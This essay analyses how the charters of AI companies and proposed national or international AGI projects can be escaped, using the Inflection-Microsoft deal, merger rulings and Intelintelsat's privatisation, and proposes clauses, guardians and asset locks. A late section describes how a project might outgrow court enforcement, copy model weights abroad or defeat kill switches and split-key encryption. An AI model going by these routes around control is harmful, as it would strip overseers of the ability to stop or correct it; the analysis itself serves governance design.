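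The remaining company turned to custom AI models for businesses under a new chief executive, Sean White, and tried to shed computing capacity it no longer needed. Axios' *Inflection caps its Pi chatbot amid enterprise pivot* (2024) reported that by August the company had fewer employees than the 50 to 70 it had started the year with and was limiting how much people could use Pi. It had considered phasing out the consumer version. Tech Brew's *Inflection’s CEO on how the startup has pivoted in the past year* (2025) reported that White was concentrating on practical business uses a year after the deal.

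The reported terms did not require Inflection to give up its public purpose, which still applied to the company. But most of the people who had carried it out now worked for Microsoft, an ordinary for-profit corporation.

Inflection's board could have refused to grant the licence and the waiver. One of its members, the third co-founder Reid Hoffman, also sat on Microsoft's board. A law requiring a shareholder vote on asset sales, such as Delaware's section 271, probably would not have applied, because a company that grants a non-exclusive licence still owns what it licenses. The large shareholders who can sue to enforce a PBC's purpose had little reason to challenge a deal that repaid them with a profit.

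Inflection might have failed to achieve its purpose even without the deal, since Suleyman told Bloomberg that the company had not found an effective business model. The deal may have let the team continue its work on consumer AI, but without the legal duty that had come with that work at Inflection.

### What the competition regulators decided

Three European authorities concluded that the deal was in substance a merger, but none of them blocked it. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) cleared it on 4 September 2024. The CMA reasoned in its *Summary of phase 1 decision* that AI technology quickly becomes obsolete without further development, so the development team is at the core of the business. Hiring a team with the relevant know-how could therefore count as a merger "even without further assets". Microsoft had also acquired access to Inflection's intellectual property, which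 let the team continue its earlier plans. The CMA found no realistic prospect of serious harm to competition, because Pi had few users and rivals could easily copy its features.

The European Commission (2024) found that Microsoft's deal with Inflection involved everything needed to transfer Inflection's market position to Microsoft. The deal was too small for automatic review, so seven EU countries had asked the Commission to examine it. They withdrew their requests after the EU's highest court ruled that countries cannot refer mergers their own laws do not let them review. Germany's competition authority called the deal a "de facto takeover" in *Taking over employees may be subject to merger control in Germany* (Bundeskartellamt, 2024). The price was above Germany's €400 million threshold, but Inflection's chatbot, Pi, had too few German users for the authority to have jurisdiction.

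The regulators looked at what the deal achieved, whereas Delaware judges usually look at which legal step a company used. This offers only limited reassurance to someone drafting a charter, because merger control protects competition. Once the CMA had decided that Microsoft's rivals and customers would be no worse off, it had no reason to ask what would happen to Inflection's public purpose.

The Bundeskartellamt's president, Andreas Mundt, said in November 2024 that his office was seeing "more and more" deals of this kind. The deals have since become much larger. In July 2025 Google agreed to pay a reported $2.4 billion to license technology from Windsurf, which made AI coding tools, and hired its chief executive and some of its researchers. The startup Cognition bought the rest of Windsurf within days. In December 2025 the chipmaker Nvidia licensed technology from a smaller competitor,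 Groq, and hired its founder, Jonathan Ross, and other staff. The reported price was about $20 billion, and Groq continued as a separate company. These deals show that a buyer can hire staff and license technology instead of taking over a valuable company, but they are not evidence that the buyers wanted to escape a charter.

### What a charter can hold back

A charter binds an organization and its directors. It cannot oblige employees to stay, and in California, where OpenAI and Inflection are based, an employment contract can do little to stop them from joining a competitor. Section 16600 of the state's Business and Professions Code voids most agreements that prevent people from working in their trade, though there are exceptions, such as for someone selling a business. Departing employees may use their general skills for a competitor, but they may not take trade secrets. The rights that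 Inflection waived for $30 million may have included claims over trade secrets, but the reports do not list those rights.

An AI company can still keep some of the things its staff would need to continue their work elsewhere:

- *Model weights* are the numbers a model learns in training. They belong to the company, and employees have no right to take a copy when they leave. Withholding the weights forces a new employer to train a replacement, which costs money and time. The advantage shrinks as models age, for the reason the CMA gave.
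- *Compute contracts* reserve the computing power needed to train and run models. Keeping them hurts leavers who start their own company, but not those who join Microsoft, which has its own data centres. They can also become a burden. After its staff left, Inflection sought a partial refund from its cloud provider, CoreWeave.
- *Licences* decide who else may use the technology. OpenAI had licensed its technology to Microsoft years before the crisis, so it could not withhold it in November 2023. Inflection could have refused a licence, and a charter could have required an independent guardian's consent to one.

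The company can also discourage employees from leaving by paying them in shares that they forfeit if they leave early. But a rich competitor can cover the loss, as Microsoft was prepared to do, and the shares also give staff a financial reason to oppose a board that puts the mission ahead of growth. OpenAI's employees had a financial reason to back Altman in 2023 because they stood to gain from the share sale if he returned. They could also threaten to leave if he didn't, because Microsoft would cover most of what they lost.

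### Leaving as a check on a bad board

The staff's threat may not count as an escape from OpenAI's charter. The signatories accused the directors of undermining the mission and called them "incapable of overseeing OpenAI". WilmerHale's findings partly support that complaint, because the board acted without a full inquiry and did not foresee that the dismissal would destabilise the company. Nadella testified that he could not get a clear explanation from the directors. OpenAI's investors could not vote the directors out, so the staff's freedom to resign was one of the few checks on a board that might have been making a serious mistake.

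Leaving can also serve a mission. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and started a company with its own public purpose. When people leave an organisation because they think it is becoming dangerous, their departure is one of the strongest warnings that outsiders and directors can get, and a rule that trapped them there would remove it.

Employees who threaten to leave in large numbers object strongly, but they may still be wrong about the mission. The 747 signatories had money at stake and could not speak for the rest of humanity, whom the mission is supposed to benefit. Their threat was powerful partly because a single investor offered to hire them all, and that investor then helped to vet the new directors. Employees who resign at their own expense put pressure on a board without giving a buyer this kind of influence. A charter can leave employees free to resign and still make it harder for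 a competitor to acquire the whole team together with the technology it needs.

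## How a charter can close the replacement route

Suppose the charter of a company building AGI bars it from training a more capable model until an outside guardian, a trust with no shares in the company, has approved its safety tests. Changing the charter's safety rules takes 80% of the shareholders' votes and the guardian's consent. The rest of the charter comes from a standard form. It lets a simple majority of the shareholders' votes merge the company, move it to another state, or elect its seven directors. The directors can sell assets or create a subsidiary by an ordinary board vote. They also fill vacancies among the trustees. Assume the general law adds no stricter requirements.

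Shareholders with 55 of the 100 votes now want to train models without the guardian. They are 25 votes short of an amendment, but they have other options:

| Escape | How it works | Real threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the safety rules | The procedure the founders had in mind | 80 votes and the guardian |
| Amend the amendment clause | The 80% rule protects the safety rules but not itself | 51 votes |
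| Merge | A shell company without the rules survives the merger | 51 votes |
| Change state | The company adopts a new charter when it arrives | 51 votes |
| Dissolve | The shareholders take the assets and start again | 51 votes, by default law |
| Sell or license the models | The buyer never agreed to the rules | Four directors |
| Create a subsidiary | The rules bind "the company", so the subsidiary does the training | Four directors |
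| Pledge the models for a loan | The company defaults and the lender takes them | Four directors and a lender |
| Replace the guardian | The board appoints friendly trustees as seats fall vacant | Four directors, over time |
| Leave | Staff do the same work elsewhere | No vote |

Four directors can therefore get around a rule that 79% of the shareholders cannot amend. The founders can fix this by redrafting the charter, and most of the clauses they need already appear in real documents.

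### A vote that depends on the result

The most useful change is to attach the vote to a result instead of a legal form:

> The company may not take any step that would let a body without these rules train or control its models, unless the step is approved by both the guardian and 80% of the shareholders' votes. This applies to any amendment, merger, consolidation, conversion, dissolution, sale, licence, pledge or other step.

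The list of methods satisfies courts that, like Delaware's, want to see words such as "by merger". The description of the result is meant to catch methods the drafters didn't think of.

The Model Benefit Corporation Legislation, a template that the nonprofit B Lab has promoted to American states, requires a "minimum status vote" before a benefit corporation can give up its status. Two-thirds of every class of shares must approve, including classes that normally have no vote. The same vote is required for a merger or conversion that would end the status, and for a sale of substantially all the assets outside the ordinary course of business.

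This vote protects the company's status as a benefit corporation, not its particular mission, so merging into a benefit corporation with a weaker mission would not trigger it. Selling a third of the assets would not trigger it either. Only shareholders vote, and they may all profit from the change. The class votes can also let a few people block a deal, since four shares would be enough in a class of nine.

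The AGI company's charter should state the 80% figure for each kind of transaction rather than rely on a statute. Delaware once required two-thirds of the shares before a public benefit corporation could drop its status or merge into a company without it. The legislature removed that requirement in 2020, leaving only the ordinary majority requirement.

The amendment clause also has to apply to changes to itself, or 51 votes could reduce the 80% to 51%. The charter should require the same 80% and consent for any large issue of voting shares, because new shares can dilute a blocking vote. Suppose opponents of an amendment hold 25 of the 100 votes, which is enough to block it. If the board sells 30 new shares to its allies, the opponents have 25 votes out of 130, or about 19%, and the amendment can pass if the guardian consents.

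If a deal's result determines whether it needs a vote, the people planning it cannot always tell whether they need one, a problem Delaware's judges would recognise. Renting a cloud provider's servers, for instance, gives that provider some physical control over the models. The charter can list ordinary dealings that need no approval, such as renting servers and selling customers access to a model. For anything else, the company could ask the guardian for a binding ruling within 30 days.

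### Locking the assets

Community interest companies, a British legal form for social enterprises, have an asset lock. Under the Community Interest Company Regulations 2005, such a company cannot transfer assets for less than full value unless they go to another asset-locked body, such as a charity, or the transfer benefits the community. If the company winds up, it pays its creditors and returns the shareholders' original capital, and anything left goes to another asset-locked body. A community interest company can become a charity, but it cannot convert back into an ordinary company. A public regulator can remove its directors.

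The weakness is the exception for full value. A community interest company that built AI could sell its best model to anyone at the market price, as long as it kept the money for the community. The public would keep the wealth but lose control of the activity, as happened with Blue Cross of California.

The AGI company needs a stricter lock on fewer assets. Its core assets are its model weights, its training code and its contracts for large amounts of computing power. The charter should let the company transfer these, at any price, only to a body that has adopted the safety rules and accepted the guardian. The company could sell everything else freely. The lock would make it harder to raise money, because lenders could not take the company's most valuable property as security and a buyer would pay less for a model that came with a guardian. British community interest companies also find it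 harder to raise money, because they may pay out no more than 35% of their distributable profits as dividends.

The charter must also cover subsidiaries. A subsidiary should have to put the safety rules in its own charter before it receives a core asset, and the parent should have to keep control for as long as the subsidiary holds the asset. Without the second duty, the company could follow the rules on the day of the transfer and sell the subsidiary a month later. Many J.Crew blockers had a comparable gap.

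A charter cannot bind a buyer who never agreed to it, so it should bar the company from completing a sale until the buyer has signed an agreement that the guardian can enforce in court. That agreement should require any later buyer to sign as well.

### The holder of the veto

Steward-owned companies give an outsider a veto. In 2018 the owners of Ecosia, a search engine in Berlin that spends its profits on planting trees, gave up their right to sell the company or take profits out of it. To make this last, they gave the Purpose Foundation a 1% stake that carries a veto over any sale of the company or change to these rules.

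A veto share works only if its holder is willing and able to use it. If the foundation changed its mind or fell under the owners' influence, its signature alone would be enough to remove the protection. A holder without staff or money may also fail to notice a breach or be unable to go to court over one.

The AGI company's guardian should hold a similar share, with a separate vote on every transaction that the new clause covers. The trustees should choose their own successors, and only a court should be able to remove them, and only for misconduct or incapacity. They also need the right to inspect the company's records and enough money of their own to sue it. Intelsat's history shows why the money matters so much.

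### Intelsat's passage from treaty body to private company

In 1971, 85 countries agreed to set up the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization (INTELSAT) to run a satellite system that would serve the whole world without discrimination. *Communication Breakdown?* (Katkin, 2005) traces how it became a private company. By the 1990s, private satellites and undersea fibre-optic cables were taking its business, and its director general complained to the US Congress that decisions required negotiation among 143 members. In 1999 the members resolved to privatise it.

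Congress then used the ORBIT Act of March 2000 to influence the terms of INTELSAT's privatisation. It barred INTELSAT from expanding its services in the United States until it met a list of conditions, and threatened to cut off most of its existing services there if it missed the deadlines. The act also prohibited any treaty body that remained after privatisation from owning shares in the new company, so such a body could not hold a veto share.

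The members' assembly approved the plan unanimously in November 2000. Amending the treaty also required ratification by two-thirds of the members, or 96 countries, but INTELSAT did not wait for them. On 18 July 2001, it transferred its satellites and nearly all its other assets, worth $3 billion, to a group of companies under Intelsat Ltd. of Bermuda. The 96th country ratified in September 2004, and the amendments took effect that November. Most of the privatisation was already over by September, according to *Intelsat Privatization and the Implementation of the ORBIT Act* (2004), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO.

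The assembly was unanimous, so no minority was outvoted. But any country that considered ratification after July 2001 was deciding on a transfer that had already happened, and refusing would not have brought the satellites back. The AGI company's charter should forbid moving core assets until every approval is final.

The treaty body survived under the acronym ITSO but had no satellites. Its main job was to make sure that Intelsat kept the system global, served poor and dependent countries, and gave everyone access without discrimination. It did this through a contract with the company called the Public Services Agreement. According to ITSO's *Chairman Document Combining All Terms of Reference* (2025), Conny Kullman signed the agreement for both sides. Moments after signing, he ceased to be INTELSAT's director general and was only the new company's chief executive.

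In 2005, Katkin expected Intelsat's public obligations to survive even a bankruptcy. Intelsat still served every country then, and investors had just bought it for $5 billion.

ITSO's account of what followed is one side of a dispute. The agreement left ITSO to negotiate its budget in good faith with Intelsat, the company it supervised, and ITSO says Intelsat paid much less than it owed. ITSO began arbitration in late 2019, with a dispute fund that the parties had set at about $620,000. Intelsat then went into bankruptcy, which stopped the arbitration before a final ruling. During the bankruptcy, ITSO had to rely on money from some of its member states, and it still owed them money in late 2025.

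Intelsat also argued that bankruptcy law let it reject the Public Services Agreement. American law allows a bankrupt company to reject an "executory contract", under which both sides still have duties. ITSO answers that it owes Intelsat no services, that the agreement gives Intelsat no right to terminate, and that Intelsat accepted its public duties in exchange for the satellites. These are good arguments, especially the last, but no court ruled on them. Intelsat came out of bankruptcy still subject to the agreement, and the agenda of a meeting that ITSO (2026) called in March included a legal analysis of the same question.

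### Licences that lapse

Intelsat probably remained subject to the agreement because it also needed radio frequencies at particular positions in orbit, which governments controlled and no satellite company can operate without. INTELSAT's members had handed their frequencies to the United States and Britain to license. ITSO (2006) petitioned the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American regulator, to tie Intelsat's licences to the public obligations and to make any successor sign an agreement too. The FCC made the agreement mandatory in 2008.

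ITSO's members put a similar rule in the treaty. If the company gives up the frequencies, misuses them or declares bankruptcy, governments may authorise their use "only by entities that have signed a public services agreement" (quoted in ITSO's *Contribution from the Director General on TORs 2, 4 6*, 2025). Members approved the rule in 2007, but it did not take effect until January 2017, which is another reason to write such clauses before the assets move.

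The licence condition was tested in 2025, when the satellite company SES bought Intelsat. According to ITSO, the FCC confirmed when it approved the purchase that SES would have the same obligations as Intelsat. Britain had not yet confirmed this as of October 2025.

A lapsing licence works only if somebody notices the breach. ITSO reports that it lacks the budget to monitor the official notices of changes in frequency use and depends on help from friendly governments. A private licence should lapse when the holder drops the rules, whether or not the holder is solvent, since under American bankruptcy law courts generally won't enforce a term that ends a contract because one side has gone bankrupt.

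The AGI company's guardian could own the core patents and the company's name and license them on condition that the safety rules stay in force. The licence would end if the company merged into a body without the rules, and it would not cover employees who left to join a competitor. A model is harder to withhold than a radio frequency, because a former licensee can keep a copy on a disk, while two companies cannot use the same frequency in the same place without interference. Running a large model for many users still takes a data centre, so a condition in the contracts for computing power, or in a government permit, would be harder to evade than one covering only the model.

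### The charter after redrafting

With these clauses in place, the 55 shareholders face a different set of thresholds:

| Escape | Threshold before | Threshold after | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amend the safety rules or the amendment clause | 80 votes and the guardian, or 51 votes | 80 votes and the guardian | The guardian may be wrong or absent |
| Merge, change state or dissolve | 51 votes | 80 votes and the guardian | Disputes over whether a deal removes the rules |
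| Sell, license or pledge core assets | Four directors | 80 votes and the guardian, unless the recipient adopts the rules | A buyer may break its promise or go bankrupt |
| Create a subsidiary | Four directors | Four directors, but the rules apply to it | Work that nobody reports to the guardian |
| Replace the guardian | Four directors, over time | A court, for misconduct or incapacity | Trustees may choose poor successors |
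| Leave | No vote | No vote, but no licence to the technology | Skills, and copies of the models |

The company itself now has no easier way to escape the rules than amending them. The charter still cannot stop staff from leaving, nor should it, but they can no longer lawfully take the technology with them.

### Proposals for a national or international AGI project

Some researchers expect governments to take over AGI development, alone or together, and have begun to draft rules for such a project. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers a single project directly controlled by the American government. It proposes a board of technical experts that could approve or block major decisions, such as training a new model or giving it wider permissions. Congress would grant this power by law, so the project's leaders could not remove it by reorganising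 the project. The board would have strong protection against those leaders but much less against the government, because a later Congress could repeal the law by the ordinary procedure.

Another approach is to forbid anyone but the chartered body to do the work. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose a single international body with the exclusive right to develop advanced AI, under a moratorium that its members would enforce. A subsidiary, a buyer or a group of departing staff could not then lawfully continue the work in any member country. This would close the replacement route more fully than any company charter could, but if the one permitted body went wrong, nobody else could lawfully take over.

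The most detailed draft is the plain-English treaty in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), published by the research organisation Forethought. The treaty is modelled on early Intelsat, and its author describes it as a work in progress and expects many details to be wrong. The United States would hold 52% of the equity, the other eight founding countries 15% between them, and countries that follow the project's rules 10%. Later members could buy the remaining 23%. Ordinary decisions would need a majority of votes, which the United States would have alone. "Major decisions", which include both amending the treaty and passing intellectual property to private companies, would need two-thirds. Many of the company charters in the earlier cases did not set the same threshold for amendment and privatisation.

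The list of major decisions still has gaps like those in the AGI company's first charter. It includes passing intellectual property to a private company, but not passing it to a government agency or selling data centres. If the last two count as ordinary decisions, the United States could make them alone.

The United States might also be able to reach the two-thirds threshold and amend the treaty by itself. Companies can buy equity but get no votes. If they bought the whole 23%, only 77% of the equity would carry votes, and the American share of those votes would be 52/77, or 67.5%. That would be enough if the threshold is two-thirds of the votes that exist. In Forethought's summary of the proposal, amendments also require the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members (six of the nine), which would prevent this. The treaty text omits that requirement, but one added sentence would restore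 it.

The draft treaty has no clause on withdrawal. A country that left would presumably lose the benefits of membership, such as the right to buy advanced chips, much as a satellite company can lose its frequencies. But half the project's computing power would be in the United States, and the draft does not settle who would control it if the United States withdrew.

### When no court stands above the project

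The clauses in the AGI company's charter work because a court or a state can undo a forbidden move. If the directors merged the company without the guardian's consent, the guardian could ask a judge to void the merger, and banks, registries and the police would follow the ruling. California could make Blue Cross give up its shares for the same reason, whereas Venezuela's Supreme Court in 1999 could not rely on other institutions to enforce its rulings.

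No AI company has yet outgrown this authority, and OpenAI is still answering to California in court, so we can only infer whether an AGI project could. It could happen gradually. A government might come to depend on a project for its defence or much of its economy, and hesitate to enforce an order that would stop the work. The project might copy its models to data centres in another country. Its leaders might also use AI systems to find ways around enforcement faster than officials could respond. It may never happen. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2026) lists, among other possibilities, that competitors soon catch up and existing governments cope. But a charter meant to last has to allow for the possibility that a project does outgrow this authority.

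In that case the charter's thresholds, like a constitution's, would hold only while enough of the people running the project chose to respect them. The guardian could still refuse consent, but a lawsuit would achieve little. The staff's willingness to refuse forbidden work would matter more, but that check would weaken as AI systems took over their jobs.

An international project might have this problem from the start. The FCC could impose conditions on Intelsat because it was a company that needed American licences. In Forethought's project, the United States would be the member most able to break the treaty, and its courts and regulators would also be the most likely to enforce it. Katkin raised a milder version of this concern about Intelsat, noting that Congress could change the laws that protected worldwide service. He thought the risk remote, partly because of American commitments in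 the World Trade Organization. Those commitments would restrain a country much less if it had just gained overwhelming power. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) leaves open whether members could enforce their commitments "even in a case where one member gains a decisive strategic advantage".

Forethought's later draft tries to address this with physical controls. The project would encrypt its model weights and give each founding member a part, so that decrypting them would require six of the nine members. The data centres would have kill switches that the leaders of every founding member could use. If the United States seized the data centres on its territory, the others could shut them down or refuse to decrypt the weights.

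These controls have the great advantage of not depending on a judge, but they also have weaknesses. Forethought proposes splitting the weights only if this is technically feasible. A model has to be decrypted to run, so a government holding the data centre might be able to copy it then. If one leader could use a kill switch alone, any founding member could threaten to stop the whole project to win an unrelated argument.

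The charter's drafters should therefore make the strictest checks apply early, while courts can still enforce them. A rule that requires the guardian's consent before training begins is more useful than a right to sue afterwards, because by then the model may already have changed who can enforce what. The same reasoning favours setting up any physical controls before the first model that would need them.

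### The case for leaving a way out

A charter that is hard to escape also binds people who have good reasons to leave. Thomas Jefferson made the classic objection in a 1789 letter to James Madison, writing that the earth belongs to the living. He calculated from mortality tables that most of the adults who adopt a constitution would be dead within about 19 years, and concluded that it should expire by then. On this view, entrenchment lets the dead govern people who never agreed to their rules.

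An AGI project's rules would probably go out of date within its founders' lifetimes. A safety test that is demanding today may be useless in two years, and a rule that requires one training method may later forbid a safer one. Forethought's draft limits the computing power that members may use to train models outside the project, but lets the project change the limit as algorithms improve. The AGI company should likewise leave technical limits to a procedure that can keep up with such changes, while entrenching its purpose and the guardian's powers. It could also let the board and the guardian tighten the rules immediately, and require the 80% vote only for loosening them.

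The guardian is a harder problem because its trustees might fall under a competitor's influence, refuse every request out of caution, or be wrong about what is safe. Under the redrafted charter, even a unanimous shareholder vote could not overrule them. Rhode Island's veto put the other American states in a similar position, and they bypassed it by adopting a new constitution.

That history is also the best argument for providing a lawful route to replacement. People determined to replace a charter may do so unlawfully if they have no lawful way, without any of the safeguards that a planned procedure could have included. Colombians likewise went around their constitution once judges had closed every lawful way to replace it. Studies of how long constitutions last also support providing a lawful route, although their measures of rigidity are unreliable.

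The AGI company's charter could allow its shareholders to replace the whole charter, guardian included, on these conditions:

- 80% of the votes approve the same published text twice, at least a year apart.
- A court finds that the new charter protects the original purpose at least as well as the old one, after hearing the guardian and the state's attorney general.
- The old safety rules stay in force, and the core assets stay where they are, until the court has ruled.

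This clause would weaken the protection somewhat, because shareholders who could not persuade the guardian might persuade a judge. But the judge would hear the guardian's objections and decide in public, and the majority would have to last a year. The risk seems smaller than that of leaving a bad guardian in place forever, at least while the courts can still enforce their rulings. If the project had become too powerful for the courts to do so, this route would be no safer than the rest of the charter.

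Founders can also schedule the replacement in advance. Intelsat's first agreements, in 1964, were explicitly temporary and committed the members to negotiate permanent ones. As Forethought recounts, the temporary agreements guaranteed the United States at least 50.5% of the votes. Talks began in 1969, and the permanent agreements took effect in 1973, after two-thirds of the members had signed. They capped the American share at 40% and moved management from an American company to Intelsat itself, so the United States gave up much of its control through a procedure it had accepted in 1964.

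Forethought's draft treaty copies this approach. Its arrangements are interim, and members must make permanent ones within five years of developing AGI or in 2045, whichever comes first. This gives later governments a chance to correct the founders' mistakes. But in 1964 the United States expected its lead in satellites to shrink, so it gave up power it thought it would lose anyway. A country whose lead in AI was growing would have less reason to keep such a promise, and five years after AGI the other members might have little left to bargain with. It would be safer to negotiate the permanent arrangements before AGI exists, and to keep the interim rules in force if members fail to agree.
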